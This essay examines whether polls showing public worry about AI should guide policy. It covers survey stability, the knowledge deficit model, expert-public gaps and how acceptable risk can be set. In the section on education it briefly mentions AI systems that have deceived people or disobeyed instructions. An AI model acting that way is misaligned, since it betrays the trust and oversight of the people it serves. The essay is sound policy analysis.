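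Nobody can observe latent opinion in advance, so anyone can claim to know what it is. A safety campaigner can predict that voters will be furious after an AI disaster, and an AI company can predict that they will be just as furious if regulation delays a cure for cancer. Both may be right. Latent opinion is therefore a poor reason to choose a particular law, though it is still a good reason to take an issue seriously while few people care about it.

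### When errors cancel out

Even if many individuals guess, the public as a whole might still give a meaningful answer. Page and Shapiro argued that it does, in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988) and in a 1992 book. In American surveys going back to 1935, they found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, the public's answers never shifted by as much as six percentage points. Among the questions asked often enough to check, only 18% showed opinion swinging back and forth over a few years.

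Page and Shapiro argue that the total can be steady even when individuals' answers are not, because random errors cancel out. Suppose 30% of the public is informed about a proposal and favours it by 60 to 40, while the other 70% answer at random. The informed group contributes 18 percentage points of support (60% of 30) and the guessers contribute 35 (half of 70). The total is 53 to 47, so the side most informed people favour still leads even though most answers are random. But its lead shrinks from 20 points to 6, which an ordinary poll could easily miss.

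Now suppose the uninformed 70% have all heard the same misleading story about the proposal, and as a result only 40% of them support it. They contribute 28 points of support instead of 35, so the proposal loses 46 to 54 even though most informed people support it. Even a weak story could do this, since support among the uninformed only has to drop from 50% to below about 46%.

| How the uninformed 70% answer | Support from the informed 30% | Support from the uninformed 70% | Total |
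|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 50 to 50 | 18 points | 35 points | 53 to 47 |
| After a shared misleading story, 40 to 60 | 18 points | 28 points | 46 to 54 |

Caplan (2008) argues in *Majorities Against Utility* that voters' errors tend to be systematic. On his reading of the evidence, people usually make the same mistakes, so their errors compound instead of cancelling out, as errors could if the public were equally ignorant but people made different mistakes.

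Althaus is also sceptical in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, and says there is little direct evidence that adding up opinions improves them in the way Page and Shapiro describe. Althaus points out that their reasoning led them to expect the public to be as sensible about the number of missiles needed for nuclear deterrence as about prayer in schools. That is hard to believe, since most people have some experience of schools and almost nobody has experience of nuclear strategy.

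Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and commentators on television news were strongly associated with changes in public opinion, and they warned that officials and others can mislead people. They mainly blame those who supply the information and think the public responds sensibly to what it hears. That may be a fair defence of the public, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether a majority holds its view because of false information.

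People seem to share some mistakes about AI. Of the three wrong descriptions of chatbots in the Searchlight Institute's survey, the one involving a database drew well over half of the people who answered incorrectly. If they had all been guessing, they would have split about evenly among the three. An error this common won't cancel out across the public, though it doesn't necessarily make people more worried about AI.

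The 70% example also assumes that the informed minority is right. That assumption makes less sense when the question is how much economic growth to give up for safety, because an uninformed person who values safety more than an engineer does is not necessarily wrong.

### What agreement between polls shows

For some questions about AI, we can calculate the largest share of people who could have answered at random. Labow reports that 8% of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly. About a third of the people who picked at random among the three answers would have chosen "too slowly", so at most about 24% of respondents can have guessed this way, far fewer than the 70% in the calculation from Converse's data. Only 9% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed independent safety standards, so at most 18% can have chosen at random between supporting and opposing them.

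People with no opinion may not split evenly between the answers, however. They may choose whatever sounds responsible or fits the last headline they saw. Suppose again that 30% of the public is informed, but that only 40% of this group wants AI to slow down, while 80% of everyone else does because of frightening stories. In total, 68% would want AI to slow down, close to AP-NORC's 64% who say "too fast". Every competent pollster would find that majority, even though most informed people would disagree with it. Apart from AP-NORC's, these figures are invented, and only evidence about how informed people answer could show whether the real public looks like this.

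An early test of whether opinions about AI change with the wording of the question came in April 2023, when Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research. Some technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for such a pause, and the polling firm YouGov had found 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition using three wordings of a similar question. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one of YouGov's versions had said more than 1,000, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the difference. But one of YouGov's versions had also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported a pause.

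The same survey got a very different result from an earlier poll on whether AI would do more good or more harm. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities found 48% and 31%, respectively. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and had offered fewer possible answers. Opinion on a pause held up fairly well under new wording, but opinion on AI in general seemed to reverse within about three months. Rethink Priorities said more research was needed to make sure such questions were not picking up "pseudo-opinions".

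The closest recent counterpart to the pause question is in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In that September poll, 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop, close to the 51% who supported a pause in 2023. The two figures are hard to compare because CBS offered a choice between slowing down and stopping, and the 2023 question did not. Someone who wants AI to slow down but not stop might have either supported or opposed a pause, so the figures could be close by chance and don't establish that opinion has stayed stable.

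Better data would require surveys that repeat the same question every year. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found a lack of high-quality surveys of this kind. They also warn that results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters word the questions, whom they ask and when. Even so, random answers are unlikely to have produced the majorities for caution that several pollsters found in 2026.

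Agreement between polls does not show that the majority is well informed, or that its opinion will last. Achen mentions the political scientist W. Lance Bennett's argument that uninformed people may hold stable opinions because they lack information, and that this lack leaves them open to leaders' symbolic appeals. American politicians have not yet given voters a clear party line on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither party to do a good job. If the parties take clearer sides, many people may change their answers to match.

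In the discussion of Jain's poll, Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of the magazine The Argument, said that public opinion on AI was forming "in real time" and that nothing about it was stable. The fairly steady majorities for going slower on AI suggest that she overstated this. But she was talking partly about a universal basic income, which voters said they would support if AI caused widespread problems. She pointed out that it could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000, and she is probably right that opinion on such details is unsettled.

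Totals can also stay steady while many individuals change their answers. If NORC asked the same question next year and 64% again said "too fast", many of them might have answered differently the first time. NORC could find out by asking the same respondents again, as Converse did. This would be fairly easy because it draws its samples from a standing panel.

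## Whether more knowledge would make the public less afraid

The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart. It asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Many of these people evidently had a fairly steady view. Someone who wants to discount public worry can accept that and still argue that people would worry less if they knew more about AI. Social scientists call this the knowledge deficit model.

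The model can be used to argue that officials should give little weight to the fear of AI that polls record, because it is only a symptom of ignorance. The argument assumes that people who know little about AI fear it more than people who know a lot, and that ignorance causes the difference, so education would reduce the fear. Bauer (2007) warns that the model helps technocratic decision makers in just this way, by disqualifying an ignorant public from taking part in science policy.

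Most of the evidence is about whether knowledge and fear are correlated, and much less is about whether ignorance causes the fear. Even if it does, officials could discount only the fear that education would remove. If people would still have half of their worries after a good course on AI, officials would need to address that half.

### Earlier technologies

Accounts of the model often begin with the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), which a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote for Britain's national academy of science. The group thought that hostility to science weakened British industry, and that knowing the basics of how everyday devices work should make the world seem less threatening. It blamed the demand for absolutely safe medicines and nuclear power stations partly on a poor understanding of risk. It also cited a 1982 American survey in which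 90% of the most interested and knowledgeable fifth of the public thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared with 66% of the least attentive three-fifths.

However, Bodmer's group did not say that officials should ignore uninformed people. It wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus", and it left the public to decide whether, for example, a new drug justified animal experiments. publicstatistic, in *Bodmer 2.0*, complains that critics have widely mischaracterised the report as promoting a deficit view. The complaint is fair on whether officials should ignore uninformed people, but the group plainly did expect knowledge to calm some fears. By 2000 the British government had moved away from the deficit model. In the foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000), the science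 minister and the trust's director wrote that most people agreed the model was "less relevant today".

Evans and Durant (1995), in *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science in Britain*, compared how well over 2,000 British respondents understood science with how much they supported it. People who understood more were slightly more favourable to science in general, but less supportive of morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos. Evans and Durant concluded that a better-informed public might support some research slightly more and constrain other research.

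Many Americans seem to see AI as morally contentious too. Eom and colleagues found that 59% expected the use of AI in science and technology to cross boundaries that should never be crossed. But only about a quarter thought it wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, so most people's moral doubts seem to be about particular uses. If the British pattern holds for AI, education could make people more favourable to AI in general but more opposed to the uses that trouble them.

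Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) ran a much larger test in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooling 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Respondents had taken short quizzes, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and had given their opinions of science in general or of particular fields, including nuclear power and genetically modified food. After allowing for age, sex and education, Allum and colleagues found a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science in general. This gives the deficit model some support, but the correlation is too small for a person's quiz score to predict their opinion well.

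The strength of the link varied little between countries but more between areas of science. An earlier study that Allum and colleagues review found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for it or strongly against it.

This doesn't make knowledge irrelevant, though some critics of the deficit model come close to saying it is. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, used survey data to test the model alongside a rival view, that people judge science largely by what they know of the politics, business and regulation around it. They found that knowledge clearly helped explain attitudes to science, though not in the simple way the deficit model assumes. *Attitudes to biotechnology* reports a similar result from a statistical model of what the public would think if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people do now. Scientific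 knowledge seemed to matter, but its effect depended on the particular use of biotechnology and on the person's place in society.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which scientists were missing some of the facts. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted many years. Scientists had assumed the soil would soon bind the caesium, as clay does, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills the caesium kept passing into the grass.

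The scientists also overlooked what the farmers knew about sheep. To test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, they fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

The farmers knew less than the scientists about radioactivity but more about hill farming, and a sensible policy needed both. A teacher or a truck driver may know how AI would affect a classroom or a trucking firm without knowing how AI works. But one case can't show how often the public has useful knowledge that experts lack, and few people know the most advanced AI models first-hand as well as a farmer knows sheep.

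### Why AI experts are more hopeful

The best evidence for the deficit model in AI is the gap between expert and public opinion. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. Stanford HAI highlights this gap in its 2026 index, along with similar gaps for the economy (69% and 21%) and medical care (84% and 44%).

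The experts were more hopeful, but they shared many of the public's worries. Seventy percent of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions, and more than half worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Job losses, by contrast, highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts, as the deficit model would predict. However, AI researchers are experts on what the technology can do. Whether employers will respond by cutting jobs is also a question of economics, and having written a conference paper on machine learning doesn't show that someone understands the labour market.

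*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when both groups picked possible harms from a list, their top three were the same: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Since the two groups put the same harms first, much of that difference may come from how much benefit they expect.

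Another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, by Bao, Calice and Brossard, supports this reading. In it, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. A further 10% of the scientists and 25% of the public were "sceptical", which presumably means that they saw high risks and few benefits. If so, about half of the scientists and slightly fewer of the public (47%) saw high risks.

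Comparing the 2024 survey of researchers with Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll doesn't show that the public worries about the wrong risks, though a defender of the deficit model might use it that way. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them, whereas most Americans in the poll were concerned about human survival. But a person can be concerned about many things and can name only one as the greatest. The researchers also answered two years earlier, before much of AI's recent progress, and they disagree among themselves about how serious the risk is.

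Experts also have more to gain from AI than most people. In the Pew survey, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Someone whose career depends on AI may sincerely overrate it. But an expert may also be right to expect a good income from AI while a cashier is right to expect to lose income because of it, and the two could then agree on all the facts and still feel differently about AI.

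The differences among experts also suggest that knowledge is only part of the explanation. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. The women had also written or presented work at AI conferences, so it seems unlikely that a difference in knowledge explains this. But the women were still about twice as likely as the public (17%) to expect a positive impact, so the gap between experts and the public isn't only because most experts are men.

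Where the experts work also seems to matter. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Those researchers may know more about the latest models, but they depend on the industry for their pay, and people who were already relaxed about AI may have been more willing to join it.

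On some questions, learning what experts think would probably make people more worried. Pew found that 62% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to predict AI's progress, their forecasts of AI's capabilities matched only 9% of the time, according to Stanford HAI. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. People who think AI is moving too fast would hardly be reassured to learn that experts expect faster progress than they do.

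### Education and everyday use

Surveys can compare members of the public by education, without relying on people who work in AI. In their University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be for society. The share who chose one of the two highest of five risk levels was 48.3% among people with a high school education or less, 49.2% among those with some college education, and 48.1% among those with a four-year degree. If worry about AI came mainly from a lack of education, the share should have fallen as education rose.

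More education did go with more support for AI research. Among graduates, 54.5% supported federal funding for it, compared with 35.2% of people with a high school education or less. The published report also gives 54.5% as the share of graduates who support AI research itself, but this appears to be an error. The total in its table on research by level of education is 46.5%, which is the overall support for federal funding. Overall support for research was 61.2%. The summary gives 68.7% as the share of graduates who support federal funding, but that is probably the share who support research. The tables on risk match the overall results, so the error doesn't affect them.

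More educated people are also more likely to want stronger rules. The Civic Health and Institutions Project asked Americans in 2025 whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. In its results, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 46% of college graduates said "not far enough", compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less. The share who said "too far" was almost the same, at 26% and 27%. Graduates were less often unsure (28%, compared with 38%), and the additional opinions among them were nearly all in favour of more regulation.

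People who use AI a lot fear it less in some ways. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about jobs (57% and 58%) and about privacy and data security (69% and 68%). Sixty-three percent of heavy users and 71% of non-users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

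Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reports similar results for October. Forty percent of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who rarely or never used it. Yet 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved the technology wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents.

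| Groups compared | Expect benefits | See risks or want more regulation |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less, and college graduates (Eom and colleagues) | 21% and 28% expect large benefits for society | 48% and 48% expect large risks for society |
| Non-users and heavy users (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 9% and 29% expect a positive impact on the country | 71% and 63% say the government has regulated AI too little |
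| The public and AI experts (McClain and colleagues) | 17% and 56% expect a positive impact on the country | About 60% and 56% worry more about too little regulation than too much |

In all three comparisons, the group that is more educated or more familiar with AI is more hopeful about it. The differences in the last column are much smaller. The industry could reasonably cite these surveys as a sign that better-informed people would be more enthusiastic about AI, but the surveys give little reason to think those people would want fewer rules.

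Worry also hasn't faded as AI has become more familiar. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew figures cited by Stanford HAI. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it had become more negative. But AI changed a great deal in those years. People may have grown more worried because there was more to worry about, and they might have been even more worried if they had known less.

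### What teaching would do

Neither education nor use of AI is a good measure of what someone knows about it. A history degree doesn't teach anyone how a chatbot works, and regular AI users in the Searchlight Institute's survey were no better than other people at describing how one works. People with more education also tend to have higher incomes. In the Wisconsin survey, 46% of people with household incomes under $35,000 supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 68% of those with incomes of $200,000 or more. Graduates may support AI research partly because they are better off and expect to gain from it.

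Testing people's knowledge directly would be better, but it wouldn't show how teaching them would affect their views. Suppose only people who already like AI choose to study it, and studying it never changes their minds. A survey would still find that people who know a lot about AI like it much more than everyone else does. The same problem arises when comparing people who use AI with people who don't, because people who dislike AI can avoid it.

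The problem also affects the case against the deficit model. The Wisconsin figures for risk are flat across levels of education, but education might have strong effects that cancel out. Graduates might worry less about AI because their jobs seem safer, but more because they have read about its dangers. To find out how knowledge affects opinion, researchers need experiments in which they inform some people and not others, and compare their opinions.

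Even a good experiment would show only the effect of the facts the researchers chose to teach. A lesson on how chatbots predict the next word might make AI seem less mysterious and so less frightening. But many of the Wisconsin respondents thought AI could only follow orders, and a lesson on how AI systems have deceived people or disobeyed instructions could well frighten some of them. Both lessons would reduce ignorance, so anyone who predicts that education will calm the public has to say what it would teach.

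## Whether acceptable risk is a question the public can answer

Teaching people about AI could change how likely they think a disaster is. It would not tell them how big a chance of disaster is worth taking for better medicines or faster economic growth. Safety advocates regard that as a matter of values, which people can judge without knowing how a chatbot works. Their argument concerns acceptable risk, the level of risk judged worth bearing for the benefits expected:

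1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how someone weighs the possible harms against the possible benefits.
2. No technical finding settles how to weigh them.
3. Ordinary people are competent to do the weighing.
4. So their judgment should count in AI policy.

People who agree on little else make versions of this argument. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write that societies need "democratic deliberation" about how much harm to human life to accept from AI, and that technologists have taken over the decision. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They blame AI safety organisations as well as companies, because they think talk of an arms race and of "speculative" existential risks has helped justify lower safety standards for military AI.

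The psychologist Michael Noetel takes catastrophic risks from AI much more seriously, but in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), he also treats the public's safety expectations as the standard AI ought to meet. He assumes without argument that people are competent to set that standard, though this is the part of his argument that most needs defending.

### Why evidence alone does not set a limit

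The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. By the same reasoning, a tester should want more evidence before declaring that an AI model can't help anyone build a biological weapon than before declaring that it can't write a good sonnet.

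Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. If a laboratory reports a 1% chance that a vaccine is contaminated, a doctor and a vet can both use that figure and reach different decisions. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%.

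The safety advocates' argument doesn't depend on whether Jeffrey is right, because even on his view someone other than the scientist has to weigh harms against benefits. The dispute matters more for whether experts can give the public a probability free of value judgments.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, gave reasons in 2000 to doubt that scientists can assess risks without making value judgments. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers several times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline growths as cancer risks needless regulation, while excluding them risks leaving people exposed to a poison. So a value judgment can affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas concluded that the consequences of errors should affect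 how much evidence scientists require, not that scientists may believe whatever suits their values.

Estimates of AI risk probably depend on more such judgments than estimates of dioxin risk did. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Their average rating was 1.23 for the statement that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes it hard to set limits.

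Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, added that people accept options, never risks by themselves, and that each option has benefits, costs and alternatives as well as risks. A patient may accept a 1% chance of death from an operation that cures cancer but refuse the same chance from one that straightens a nose. Fischhoff and colleagues found value judgments in all three of the approaches they examined for setting limits on risk, which were trusting professionals, using the risks that society already tolerates as a standard, and applying formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis.

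Economists who have tried to calculate how much AI risk is acceptable also start from values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of AI catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth, and calls this a normative question. The answer depends on how much people value extra wealth compared with survival, which research on AI models can't show.

### How values and beliefs combine

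Values alone do not settle the matter. Suppose the alternative to building a powerful AI system is to build nothing, which has a value of 0. Success has a value of 1, and a catastrophe is *L* times as bad as success is good, so its value is −*L*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the average value of going ahead is (1 − *p*) − *pL*. This is above 0 only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *L*), so that fraction is the highest risk worth taking.

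Imagine that the true probability is 2%, and that three people apply the rule:

| Person | How bad catastrophe is (*L*) | Highest risk worth taking | Risk the person believes in | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 4.8% | 2% | Go ahead |
| Ben | 200 | 0.5% | 2% | Stop |
| Cara | 20 | 4.8% | 20% | Stop |

Ana and Ben agree on the facts, so further study of AI would not resolve their disagreement. Cara shares Ana's values and wants to stop only because she is wrong about the risk. If someone convinced her that the risk was 2%, she would go ahead.

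A pollster who asks whether companies should stop will get the same answer from Ben and Cara. An official who wants to respect people's values has reason to give weight to Ben's answer, but to correct Cara's mistake before weighing hers. The official can't tell them apart without more questions. The pollster could ask how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, or state a probability and ask whether they would accept it. The Quinnipiac question on slowing AI down did neither, so its result could come from many people like Ben, many like Cara, or a mixture.

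Beliefs about the probability vary enough to matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at about 50%. The median was 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, from which the organisers adapted the question. The gap is a poor measure of how far the general public differs from researchers, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and the two surveys differed in wording, format and date.

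Someone with *L* = 10 would accept a risk of up to about 9%, so they would go ahead based on the researchers' median but stop based on the audience's. They would also stop based on the researchers' mean, which was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher answers than most of their colleagues. Even the choice between the experts' median and mean can therefore reverse the decision.

The formula also shows what some people in the industry might be assuming. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% while their companies continued to develop AI. On this simple rule, someone who puts the risk at 10% and goes ahead must think that a catastrophe would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good. Someone who puts it at 25% must think that it would be less than three times as bad.

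The executives may not hold such startling values. If an executive thinks a rival would build the same system anyway, they would expect stopping to remove little of the risk, so they would have no reason to compare the project with having no AI at all. Fischhoff's point about options applies here too. Members of the public might also answer differently depending on whether they imagine that everyone stops or only one company does.

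### What people say they would tolerate

Few surveys have asked people whether they would accept a stated probability of AI catastrophe. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which Noetel helped to run, asked 933 Australians in 2025. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

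On the simple rule, someone who refuses a 1% risk must think a catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as those benefits are good. The question stated the risk, so respondents who took the question at face value could not have made Cara's mistake. But some may have doubted that AI would solve climate change or that the risk would stay at 1%. Others may have objected to anyone taking such a gamble for the whole world, whatever the odds. The other half presumably accepted the risk or were unsure, so the public was divided, and the result doesn't give regulators a single limit to adopt.

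There was more agreement on waiting. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. But people don't have to be very cautious to prefer a delay. The person with *L* = 10 would go ahead at a 5% risk if the only alternative were no advanced AI, because going ahead would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If the delay left the benefits untouched, waiting would be worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 10, or about 0.95, so this person would wait unless the delay destroyed about half the benefits. Ben would wait too, so the 80% may include people with very different values.

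The survey's comparison with aviation is harder to interpret. Ninety-four percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and Noetel says that experts' estimates make it at least 4,000 times riskier. The article compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 300 people per aircraft, that would kill roughly 550,000 people a year, about 3,700 times the 150 or so who die on commercial flights. The 4,000-fold ratio therefore seems to compare average deaths per year, with the expected deaths from an unlikely but enormous catastrophe spread evenly over time.

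The gap is much smaller by the standard of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, which Khlaaf and Myers West describe as about the level of risk people accept in routine living. The lowest expert estimate that Noetel cites is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would average about one in 3,700 a year, nearly three times Starr's limit.

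Both calculations treat a death in a global catastrophe like any other death. Many people would think it much worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die over centuries, because nobody would be left. The choice of standard is therefore a value judgment too. The Australians who chose the standard of aviation may not have known how strict it was, and they didn't have to give anything up to choose it. Most people would probably like cars to be as safe as airliners, but they still drive.

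### Whether ordinary people weigh risks well

In 1969, Starr tried to infer which risks people accept from what they already do. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, and estimated that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Using a chatbot is mostly voluntary, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used one. If Starr's pattern holds for AI, people could reasonably demand a far stricter limit on the risk of catastrophe than on the risks users choose to take.

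His method assumes that people know the risks they take and have a real choice. Someone who works in a dangerous mine may know little about lung disease, or may have no other job offer, so going to work doesn't prove that they find the danger acceptable. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were neutral on basing AI limits on the risks people seem to accept in everyday life (−0.02). They mildly favoured using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

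The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank the risks of 30 activities and technologies. In results that Slovic summarised in 1987, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Ordinary people could estimate those deaths moderately well when asked, but they also judged risk by how much dread a danger caused, whether it could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had any control over it, and how well science understood it.

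This is some evidence that ordinary people are competent to weigh risks. A person who thinks one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one hasn't made a factual mistake. Governments make similar distinctions. In Khlaaf and Myers West's account, Starr distinguished the danger to society as a whole from the danger to each individual, and thought that democracies use both to decide what is safe enough.

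The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that dread can also mislead people, because when an outcome is frightening enough, they focus on how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. In an experiment that illustrates this, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. The threat of pain made people much less sensitive to the odds.

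If people think about AI catastrophe in this way, their answers can't supply a numerical limit. Someone who refuses a 1% risk might also refuse one in a million because the word "extinction" makes them ignore the number, rather than because they have judged catastrophe to be a million times as bad as success is good. A survey could test whether people ignore the number by giving different probabilities to randomly chosen groups. If about as many people refused one in a million as refused 1%, that would support Sunstein's worry. The Australian results on delay, as Noetel reports them, cover only one reduction in risk, from 5% to 0.5%, so they can't show whether people would have cared about a smaller reduction.

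In 2006, Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein that people's views of risk partly express their idea of a good society. People who value individual enterprise tend to play down the dangers of industry, while people who distrust inequality tend to stress them. They said a government that let experts correct these views as errors would be overruling citizens' values while claiming only to correct their facts. Sunstein answered that how many people a pollutant kills is still a factual question, and that a person's cultural outlook can lead them to the wrong answer.

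Both sides have a point, which is awkward for the safety advocates. If values influence what people believe about the facts, a high estimate of the danger may partly express values, and an official should not dismiss it as simple ignorance. But this influence also makes it harder to tell Ben from Cara, because someone who hates what AI companies are doing to society may therefore find it easy to believe that AI will kill everyone.

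There is little sign so far that views of AI's dangers follow party loyalty. Eom and colleagues found that 47% of Republicans, 49% of Democrats and 50% of independents rated AI's risk to society at one of the two highest levels. Cultural outlook may still influence these views, since party is only a rough guide to how people think society should work.

Another difficulty is that 49% of respondents in the same survey chose one of the two highest levels for AI's risk to society, but only 24% did so for the risk to themselves. They may have been thinking of other people's interests, as citizens should. Or, like many people, they may expect misfortunes to happen to somebody else, in which case they might accept too much risk for themselves or demand too much protection for others.

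On this evidence, ordinary people are better at saying what matters to them than at turning it into a number. They can sensibly ask for a stricter limit on dangers that nobody chose and that could kill millions at once. We have much less reason to trust a poll to decide between 0.5% and 5%, though Ana and Ben's disagreement depends on that difference. But experts aren't obviously better at choosing between the two, because they can know how a model works without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits.

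### Who sets the limits now

Regulators in some other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The online post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* adds that the US nuclear regulator wants a plant to add less than 0.1% to people's existing risk of cancer or early death.

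Khlaaf and Myers West say that American safety limits came mostly from deliberation involving elected representatives, regulators and experts. None of these limits came from an opinion poll. They object that technologists now make this decision for AI, when it belongs to democratic institutions. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. One can accept all of this and still think that legislators should set the limit without following the polls.

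Companies mostly set their own risk limits for advanced AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union also said they would define such limits, and both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

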